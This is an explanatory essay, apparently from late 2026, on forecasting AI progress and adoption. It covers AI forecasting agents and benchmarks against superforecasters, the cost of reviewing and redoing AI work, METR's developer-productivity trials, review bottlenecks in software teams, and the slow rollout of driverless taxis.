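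Skilled forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it slightly for the case at hand. This makes them less likely to overreact to exciting product demonstrations. The method works less well when there are only two years of relevant history, or when progress has sped up.

Superforecasters can change their minds, however. In 2025 they expected slightly less AI progress than the experts did. By spring 2026 their median date for AI to reach 80 per cent success on eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years before the experts'. Their average answer to a repeated question about AI's importance by 2040 had also risen about twice as much as the experts' over nine months.

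Members of the public expect slower progress on most questions, and their median for the eight-hour tasks was 2037. Careless answering doesn't seem to explain this, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference in expected progress between members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies and those who hadn't.

Metaculus users decide for themselves whether to join and which questions to answer. People who volunteer to forecast AI may be more excited or more worried about it than others, which could bias the crowd's forecasts. Still, according to Metaculus, the crowd's combined forecast would have ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

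Staff at AI companies know about unreleased models, which is a big advantage for forecasts of the next few months, but their firms raise money on the promise of rapid progress. LEAP found little difference between the forecasts of experts in industry and those in universities or policy. But the heads of leading AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the panel. If there is a bias, it may affect executives more than engineers.

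Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is good advice for institutions, but individual forecasters should still consider the predictions of those organisations' executives. Todd (2026) judges in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that executives were only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while superforecasters, researchers and the public underestimated the pace of progress.

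Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts from surveys, markets and models of computing power have all moved earlier, and treat this as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent. The methods are probably less independent than that, because survey respondents, traders and volunteer forecasters read the same announcements and often one another's forecasts.

### How a forecasting agent works

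A forecaster can now also ask an AI system. A forecasting agent is a language model in a scaffold built for answering questions about the future, and the scaffold can be simple. The agents that Metaculus runs as a benchmark first search for recent news. Following a prompt of about 30 lines, the model then writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, how the answer could be no, how it could be yes, and finally a probability. The agent makes the forecast five times and submits a combined answer.

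Developers who compete for prizes build more elaborate systems. Cassi AI's agent breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, discards old or irrelevant results, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. According to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, the main advantage of agents is that they can ground nearly every part of a forecast in historical base rates. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

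The extra work seems to help. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of Metaculus' simple agents placed second among 96 bots. In spring 2026, the best one placed eighteenth among 173.

Agents repeat a forecast because a single run is noisy. Suppose each run scatters independently around the agent's own average with variance σ². Averaging n runs lowers the expected Brier score by

σ²(1 − 1/n).

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested an agent based on GPT-5.1 that scored 0.152 in a single run. Combining ten runs lowered the score by 6.6 per cent, or about 0.010. If they used a plain average, the variance of the forecasts across runs was about 0.011 and the standard deviation about 0.105, so a typical run's forecast was about ten percentage points from the agent's average.

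Averaging can't remove a mistake that every run makes, though. The Metaculus prompt includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for most elections but poor for an automation rate that more than doubled within five months.

Agents also give inconsistent forecasts. They usually answer each question separately, so the probabilities of an event and its opposite may not add up to 100 per cent. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile an agent's forecasts on related questions, using the agent's reasoning as well as its probabilities. The model removed more than 80 per cent of the inconsistency and lowered the Brier score by 9.3 per cent. When they gave the model only the probabilities, the score improved by only 2.7 per cent.

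A forecaster can check an agent's forecasts for contradictions by hand. For the design question, she can ask how likely an AI system is to match the freelancer on at least 40, at least 50 and at least 60 of the 100 jobs. The probability can't increase as the threshold rises. If the agent gives 45 per cent for at least 50 jobs and 52 per cent for at least 60, at least one answer is wrong, and reading the reasoning behind both may show which.

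AI forecasts can also be cheaper and faster. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes.

### Agents against skilled people

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, July 2025) found that the best language models still did worse than top forecasters on 464 Metaculus questions. The gap has since largely closed.

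Metaculus sets a team of its ten best-performing bots against ten professional forecasters chosen for their records. It selects the bots on one set of questions and compares the teams on another, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the questions that count. On a question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(p_bots/p_professionals).

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.0 against the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the actual outcome a probability of about 57 per cent when the professionals gave it 70 per cent. In spring 2026 the bots averaged −1.25, equivalent to 69 per cent against the professionals' 70. The 95 per cent interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, so the bots may have been slightly worse or slightly better than the professionals. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every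 bot.

In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to everybody, Preseen's AI agent came third. In the summer cup, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning system alone in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. These results don't settle whether AI systems forecast better than the best humans, who don't necessarily enter. The cup's questions also resolve within about four months, which is at the short end of the near term.

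The best-known result comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its dataset questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, while its market questions come from prediction markets and sites such as Metaculus. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with Cassi's agent first among them.

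For Cassi's agent the p-value was 0.41. If the agent and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41 times in 100. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not detect a difference in accuracy, but that does not establish that there is none, and the institute says only that parity is likely. It also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and accounts for the time since then with a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

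Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, though they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to object, but randomised trials have found that teams beat individuals. The parity claim is therefore about skilled people working in worse conditions than usual.

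A second objection is that the agents may be copying market prices. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer on a forecasting forum, checked the 527 forecasters in ForecastBench as of August. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the prices they had been given, and none reliably beat those prices after correcting for the number of tests. One of Cassi's agents and the superforecasters' median came closest.

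People and machines may have tied on market questions partly because both stayed near the market price. Dataset questions avoid this problem, and the agents are at least as strong on them. But a question about brochures has neither a market price to copy nor a long data series to consult, so neither half of ForecastBench resembles it closely.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a founder of Preseen who expects AI systems to dominate consumer prediction markets soon. If they do, an AI agent's forecast and a market price will no longer be separate pieces of evidence.

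### Conditional questions and AI progress

Plans usually depend on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. A design agency might ask how likely it is to lose half its logo work if the price of the best AI system falls by half. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement, and a new test is under way.

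Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help the agency decide anything. Prices may fall in the same year that models improve, and the agency may lose work because of the better models. The forecast would then be high even if the price cut had no effect. One proposed remedy is to have an AI agent forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in price. That would be far too much work for people, but no study has yet shown that it works for agents.

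Questions about AI progress itself may be harder still. Astral Codex Ten says that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated progress every year, and gives two possible explanations. The first is that errors about AI capabilities are correlated, so the misses may amount to a single one, and the next could be an overestimate. The second is that, in AI, starting from base rates may work worse than trusting a theory, such as the regular improvement of models with more computing power. If so, an agent built around base rates would share this weakness. According to the institute's researchers, telling the agent to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because it just raises every AI forecast without working out the consequences.

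No published test seems to have scored forecasting agents separately on questions about AI progress. The closest is probably *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested six language models on 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79 per cent of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for always answering no.

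It also predicted that advances made after its training data ended would come 9.5 months later than they did, on average, but the design of the test explains part of this error. The test included only advances published by March 2026, so it left out any that were delayed past that date. A forecaster who rightly allowed for the chance of a delay would therefore have looked too late on average. The models also lacked the search tools and repeated runs of a forecasting agent, except in a smaller experiment in which extra information improved their results.

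A direct test would not be difficult. Agents and professionals would answer a few hundred questions about benchmark scores, model releases, prices and usage before the outcomes were known. Metaculus already has some of the data, because its spring tournament included questions about AI, but it published the scores by question type, not by subject.

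## Estimating whether a system saves time or money

An AI system that does 40 per cent of jobs well enough can still cost its user money, because someone has to check every job and redo the failures. Running the system often costs less than either. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the checking and redoing to judge whether a system will be worth using, and people who know the technology well have got this badly wrong.

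### Running, reviewing and redoing

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of using AI on GDPval's published tasks by imagining a professional who tries a model before doing the job herself. She runs the model and reviews the result, and if it isn't good enough she does the whole task. Her expected cost is

C = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of reviewing its work, w the chance that the work is good enough, and H the cost of doing the task by hand. With minutes in place of dollars, the same formula gives her expected time.

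For H, they multiplied the hours that the task writers had reported by the median wage in each occupation, which came to $361 on average for 404 minutes of work. For R, they used the time that expert graders took to judge a task for the first time, 109 minutes on average, or $86. For w, they used the model's win rate, not counting ties. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents a task and won 39.0 per cent of its comparisons, so its expected cost was

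0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 ≈ $307.

That is a saving of $54, or 15 per cent. Without review and redoing, GPT-5 would look 474 times cheaper than a professional.

| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper, model cost only | Times cheaper, with review and redoing | Times faster, with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
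| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

A figure below 1 means the professional would have done better without the model. She saves money only if the win rate w is greater than (M + R)/H. For GPT-5, the break-even win rate is 24 per cent for money and 28 per cent for time.

She could also run the model several times before giving up. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the difference between her expected cost after up to n attempts and the cost of doing the task by hand is

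[1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] × [(M + R)/w − H].

The first bracket is always positive, so whether she gains or loses depends on the sign of the second. Further attempts increase the gain or loss but can't turn one into the other. With unlimited attempts, GPT-5 becomes 1.63 times cheaper than working by hand, while GPT-4o nearly doubles the cost. In practice, a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would improve her instructions after a failure and review the next attempt faster.

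### A café's brochure and a medicine leaflet

Suppose a café usually pays a freelancer $200 for a brochure. An AI system does the job for $5 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and the manager needs 24 minutes to check the result, which costs $20 at $50 an hour. The expected cost is

5 + 20 + 0.6 × 200 = $145,

so the café saves $55 per brochure.

Suppose a drug company pays the same $200 for a leaflet, and the same system succeeds equally often. A pharmacist has to check every dose and warning, which costs $90. The expected cost of using the system is 5 + 90 + 120 = $215, so the company loses $15 per leaflet. It would still lose $10 if the system were free. At the current system price, the company saves money only if review costs less than $75.

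Both examples assume that a failed attempt is worthless, which is often too pessimistic. The translators in Autodesk's trial corrected poor drafts and still saved time. If fixing a failed leaflet cost half as much as starting again, the drug company's expected cost would fall to $155.

The definition of success matters even more. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a GPT-5 document as a failure unless a grader preferred it to the professional's. If they had counted every document fit for use as a success, about 80 per cent of the total, the expected cost of a GDPval task would have dropped from $307 to $159. They also left out the cost of checking the professional's own work, though most employers would check it.

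Other omissions make the saving look too large. The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. About 1.8 per cent of GPT-5's work failed catastrophically. If reviewers missed a tenth of these failures, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed failure would cancel the $54 saving. A mistake in a sales brochure would usually cost much less than that, but a wrong diagnosis could cost much more.

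The published ratios also match a calculation from averages, which can overstate savings because models won more often on short tasks. Suppose half the tasks cost $100 each by hand and the model succeeds on 60 per cent of them, while the other half cost $622 each and it succeeds on 20 per cent. The average success rate is 40 per cent and the average cost is $361, so multiplying them gives a saving of $144 per task. The true average saving is $92 per task, or $6 after subtracting $86 for review.

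### Which vision tasks were worth automating

Before general models became common, building the system was usually the largest cost. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how often building one was worthwhile in computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. Earlier studies had mostly counted tasks that AI might be able to do, without estimating whether an employer would gain by using it.

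They went through O\*NET's task descriptions and identified 420 tasks that a vision system could perform, such as examining trays to make sure nothing is missing. In an online survey, people familiar with the work said how accurate a system would have to be and what extra training data would cost. Svanberg and colleagues then estimated the cost of a system that only just met the human standard. They spread it over a five-year life:

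cost = engineering + data + training + Σ [(maintenance + new data)/(1 + d)ᵗ + (running + retraining)/((1 + d)(1 + m))ᵗ],

where the sum runs over years t from 0 to 4. The discount rate d, 5 per cent, makes later spending count for less. The rate m, 22 per cent, is how fast they expected computing to get cheaper. Only running and retraining benefit from m, so cheaper computing does little for a system whose main costs are engineers and data.

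Svanberg and colleagues use the term "minimum viable scale" for the size at which a company breaks even on a system. Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save at most $14,400 a year, or about $65,000 over five years at the same discount rate. If the system cost $150,000 to build and $30,000 a year to maintain, or about $286,000 over the same period, a company would need 22 bakers to break even.

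They found that, at the costs of the time, the vision tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 per cent of the wages paid for vision tasks. The Decoder adds that 36 per cent of non-farm jobs in the United States had at least one task that computer vision could automate, and 8 per cent had at least one worth automating. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 per cent of employees' pay, so those worth automating accounted for roughly 0.4 per cent.

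The study assumed that each firm would pay for its own system and that the system would replace the human on the whole task. Both assumptions are now dated. A bakery can now send photos of its flour to a general model and pay per photo, which removes most of the fixed cost.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, drops the assumption of full replacement. Each gain in accuracy costs more as a system nears perfection, so a firm may do best to automate part of a task and leave the difficult cases to people. Suppose a task costs $100,000 a year in wages. A system that costs $20,000 a year and saves 60 per cent of the labour gains the firm $40,000 a year. Spending another $80,000 a year to raise the saving to 95 per cent would save only $35,000 more in wages, a loss of $45,000 a year on the extra spending.

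Li and colleagues estimate that, for individual firms, about 11 per cent of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The difference between this figure and the earlier 23 per cent isn't a trend, because the two studies modelled costs and defined automation differently. Li and colleagues also found that the share rises sharply if one supplier can sell a system to every firm that does the same task. A forecaster should probably give this result more weight than either percentage, because general models are sold this way.

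### Price per token and price per task

AI companies charge for text by the token, which is usually a short word or part of a longer one. The price of a million input tokens from OpenAI's main general model fell from $30 for GPT-4 at its launch in 2023 to $1.25 for GPT-5 in 2025. People who extend this trend expect AI work to become almost free, but companies' bills are rising. Bills can rise while token prices fall because newer systems use far more tokens on each task.

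Dividing the cost of a professional's work by the cost ratios published in GDPval gives about 7 cents per attempt for GPT-4o and 76 cents for GPT-5. GPT-5's tokens were no more expensive than GPT-4o's at the time, so most of the increase must come from GPT-5's longer reasoning and greater tool use.

| Average cost per GDPval task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $0.07 | $0.76 |
| Model cost per success | $0.56 | $1.95 |
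| Model and review cost per success | $689 | $222 |

By the second measure, the price of a completed task more than tripled, but by the third it fell by two thirds. The third measure is closer to what an employer pays, and token prices hardly affect it.

Token costs matter more in software development, where agents may work for hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that gave its developers AI tools without spending limits. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Over the same months, the number of pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it joins the main version. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold.

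This probably overstates the rise in the price of comparable work. Some developers had switched to Claude Code from another tool, Cursor, whose cost is missing from the figures. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026, so developers were paying for bigger changes. Still, the figures show no drop like the steep fall in token prices.

On long freelance projects, the cost of running the model can determine whether it saves money. If Fable 5 used its whole $150 allowance on a $200 project in the Remote Labor Index and review cost $20, it would need a success rate of 85 per cent to break even. A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates of the price per token, the number of tokens per attempt and the success rate. For work that older models already do well, the number of tokens needn't grow, so the price per task should fall with the price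 per token. For work at the limit of what models can do, users tend to spend the savings from cheaper tokens on more attempts and longer reasoning.

### METR's 2025 trial

The formula uses an assumed value for the time a professional spends on instructions, review and repairs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR measured the effect of that time directly.

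METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who knew their projects well, having worked on them for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 contributions each. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do work they wanted to do anyway.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were listed first, developers couldn't make them look easier or more numerous after learning that AI was available. Studies that count lines of code or pull requests lack this protection, since AI may produce longer code or more pull requests for the same result.

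The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on any changes a colleague requested afterwards.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The experts received a detailed description of the trial and a payment that depended on their accuracy. The table converts each answer into minutes for a task that would take two hours without AI.

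| Source | Effect of allowing AI on completion time | Two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 143 minutes |

Even after weeks of using the tools, the developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Their error was specific to the effect of AI, since their predictions of how long individual tasks would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

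The 95 per cent interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so the effect could have been trivial, but the result is very hard to reconcile with the experts' forecasts. Comparing average times directly gives a slowdown of 34 per cent. Becker and colleagues report a lower figure because their regression corrects for task difficulty. Judging by the developers' own predictions, the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

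Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for why the developers took longer with AI and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI and used it even though it slowed them down, they knew the code so well that AI could add little, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative, because the trial was too small to test 21 explanations.

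The experts may have relied too much on earlier experiments, in which developers worked 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, but on artificial tasks. The 56 per cent figure came from writing a basic web server, a task that probably appears many times in the models' training data. Becker and colleagues expect AI to help more in small new projects and unfamiliar code, and they warn against assuming the slowdown applies to other settings or later models.

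The trial also left out some tasks that developers didn't want to do without AI, a weakness that later became much worse. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also thought that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, working on more varied projects for $50 an hour and providing data on over 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

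Taken at face value, the results suggest that AI went from slowing the original developers down to speeding them up, although neither interval excludes a slight slowdown. But METR considers the data an unreliable measure of AI's current effect and only very weak evidence of how much that effect has grown.

The main problem with the trial's design is that developers had become less willing to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had kept back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 5 per cent of the time on seven of them and 70 per cent on the other three. The average saving is 24.5 per cent. If he keeps those three tasks out of the trial, it measures a saving of only 5 per cent.

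Some participants also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest tasks, working by hand would look faster than it is. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long each task had taken. Lower pay probably also drove away some developers. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one.

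*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, tried to fill in the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20 per cent, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI and doesn't offer the number as a best guess. Asking developers directly is cheaper, and METR did this in a survey in May. But METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately, and the original trial shows how wrong such answers can be.

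METR is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer works entirely with or entirely without AI. But fixed tasks lose the realism that made the first trial valuable, and few heavy users of AI would agree to work entirely without it.

A forecaster in November 2026 therefore has no good randomised estimate of how much current tools speed up experienced developers. The slowdown found in 2025 is a poor starting point because the tools and the developers' habits have changed. The evidence better supports a moderate speed-up with a wide range, from small gains in old code to large gains in new projects.

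### More code and a few more releases

Observational studies cover far more people than a trial, and they can follow work after the code is written. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, before the tools were so widespread. To check that ordinary year-to-year growth didn't explain the difference, it ran the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI.

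The study covered three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code with the developer, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
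| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions of a program) | 1.3 times |

A forecaster who measured lines of code would predict a much larger change than one who measured releases, which suggest a useful improvement. Comparing commits with releases is slightly unfair because, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't publish software directly. Without those agents, commits rose 140 per cent instead of 180, still far more than the 30 per cent rise in releases.

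A published program may go unused. Demirer and colleagues also examined four application marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new applications had risen since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store, but their total use in the first three months after launch hadn't risen in any of the four. More of the new applications failed to reach even a modest audience. These may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and it measures quality only by ratings and downloads.

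He and colleagues followed 802 developers at their company for 28 months. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by pull requests accepted per engineer. The company reached the goal in April 2026, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

The announcement had little effect. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers whose use hadn't changed in the same months. Output rose about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI, kept rising with experience, and had doubled after about nine months. Their preferred estimate of the overall gain is 1.46 times, but some of their other statistical methods give much smaller effects. The gain was 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022 and only 12 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in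 older ones. The result for older projects fits METR's result for mature code.

The extra work fell to reviewers. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Many of the human reviews were approvals without a comment.

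He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The proportion of changes that developers later undid stayed about the same, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusual numbers of fixes. These checks would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The study doesn't measure how much customers gained, since it counts pull requests instead of finished features. The average change grew larger, which suggests that the developers weren't simply splitting their work to meet the goal.

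### How the next step becomes the limit

A process with several stages can go no faster than its slowest stage. Suppose a design agency's designers can finish 20 brochures a week, its account managers can agree changes with clients on 24, and its printer can handle 30. The agency delivers 20 a week. If AI doubles the designers' capacity to 40, the agency delivers 24, a gain of 20 per cent, and 16 drafts pile up every week. If AI then doubles the account managers' capacity to 48, the agency delivers 30, the most its printer can handle.

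Real stages aren't quite so rigid, because people can spend a little less time on each draft when there are more of them. Demirer and colleagues describe this with an elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Zero means that extra drafts are useless without extra human work, and higher values mean that drafts can make up for some of it. Their data suggest a value of 0.25. If drafts (A) and human work (H) count equally and both start at 1, output is

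Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the drafts raises output by 21 per cent, and multiplying them by ten raises it by 26 per cent. Even infinitely many drafts would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are a simplification, but the example shows how a very large increase in lines of code can produce only a small increase in releases, especially when the work passes through several such stages.

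The limit rises when somebody speeds up the next stage or skips it. The software company's reviewers could not have handled three times as many changes by working as before. The company accepted that many by letting software do much of the reviewing, with an unknown loss of quality. A drug company couldn't do the same with its leaflets if the law required a pharmacist to sign them.

To forecast finished work, the forecaster should therefore list the stages, estimate the capacity of each, and consider which one AI will improve next. Past output alone is a poor guide because output can stay nearly flat while AI improves a stage that isn't the bottleneck, then rise quickly when AI improves the one that is. At the agency, doubling the designers' speed again would not raise output, but a tool that helped the account managers would raise it by a quarter.

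## Forecasting how fast a working system is adopted

A system can pass its tests and still take decades to reach ordinary customers. Driverless taxis are the best-documented example, because companies promised them by particular dates and Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market, now announces how many rides it sells. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist for fifty years, recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By May 2024, 37 years after the talk, Waymo was selling 50,000 rides a week.

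### Early promises and Brooks's scorecard

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty predictions about self-driving cars that company executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those had come true. He doesn't accept a car as self-driving if it calls a remote human for help, so a more lenient judge might have passed a few.

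Brooks published his dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Event | No earlier than | What has happened | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed pick-up points | 2021 | Cruise and Waymo were carrying passengers in San Francisco by 2023 | Correct, since remote staff still helped the cars |
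| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas | Correct, called 18 months early |
| Driverless taxis in one city with any pick-up and drop-off point | 2032 | Waymo has offered something close to this in San Francisco since 2024 | Still open, because of the remote staff |
| Electric cars reach 30 per cent of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5 per cent in 2025 | Correct, called six months early |

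He made the two early calls in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. His record is much better than the executives', but the format helps him. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so somebody who had written 2060 beside every event would have a perfect score today. He also gave no probabilities, so his predictions can't be given a Brier score.

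The verdicts also depend on the definition of "driverless". For the fifty-city prediction, Brooks agreed to count services with remote helpers. Under the same rule, his 2032 prediction would have been off by eight years.

Brooks called the fifty-city prediction early because he expected Waymo to only double its five cities in 2026 and thought it could not then quintuple them in 2027. But Waymo tripled them, to 15 metropolitan areas, and tripling again would give 45. Several of the hundred biggest cities, such as Mesa and Chandler near Phoenix, are suburbs of others on the list, so 15 areas contain more than 15 of those cities. Brooks will probably turn out to be right, but 90 per cent seems a better forecast than certainty.

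### What holds back a car that can drive

Measuring rare failures takes a lot of driving. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives Waymo's own safety figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes in total, which is plenty to show a difference from human drivers.

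Deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If r is the rate per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when

n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show, at the usual level of confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers. Waymo took years to cover that distance. It now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, but after a major software change it is unclear how much the earlier miles still count.

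Rare failures also happen more often as a fleet grows. At 50 million miles a quarter, a fault that occurs once in a million miles occurs about every other day. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, although the rate per mile was falling. Residents and politicians hear about the crashes, but few of them consider the rate per mile.

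Machines that share software can also fail together. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed and stopped cars blocked junctions. Human drivers make mistakes separately, so they rarely fail in large numbers for the same reason.

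A single accident can lead to a company's closure, even when injury statistics alone would not predict it. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. The company had not been open about the details. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and shut it down about a year later.

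Before opening in a city, Waymo maps the streets and gets permission to operate. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, says in Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) that this sometimes takes only months but goes much more slowly where a city or state has no rules on robotaxis. Weather adds to the work. Brooks noted in January that Waymo had made no promise about cities with heavy snow, but in September it opened in snowy Denver.

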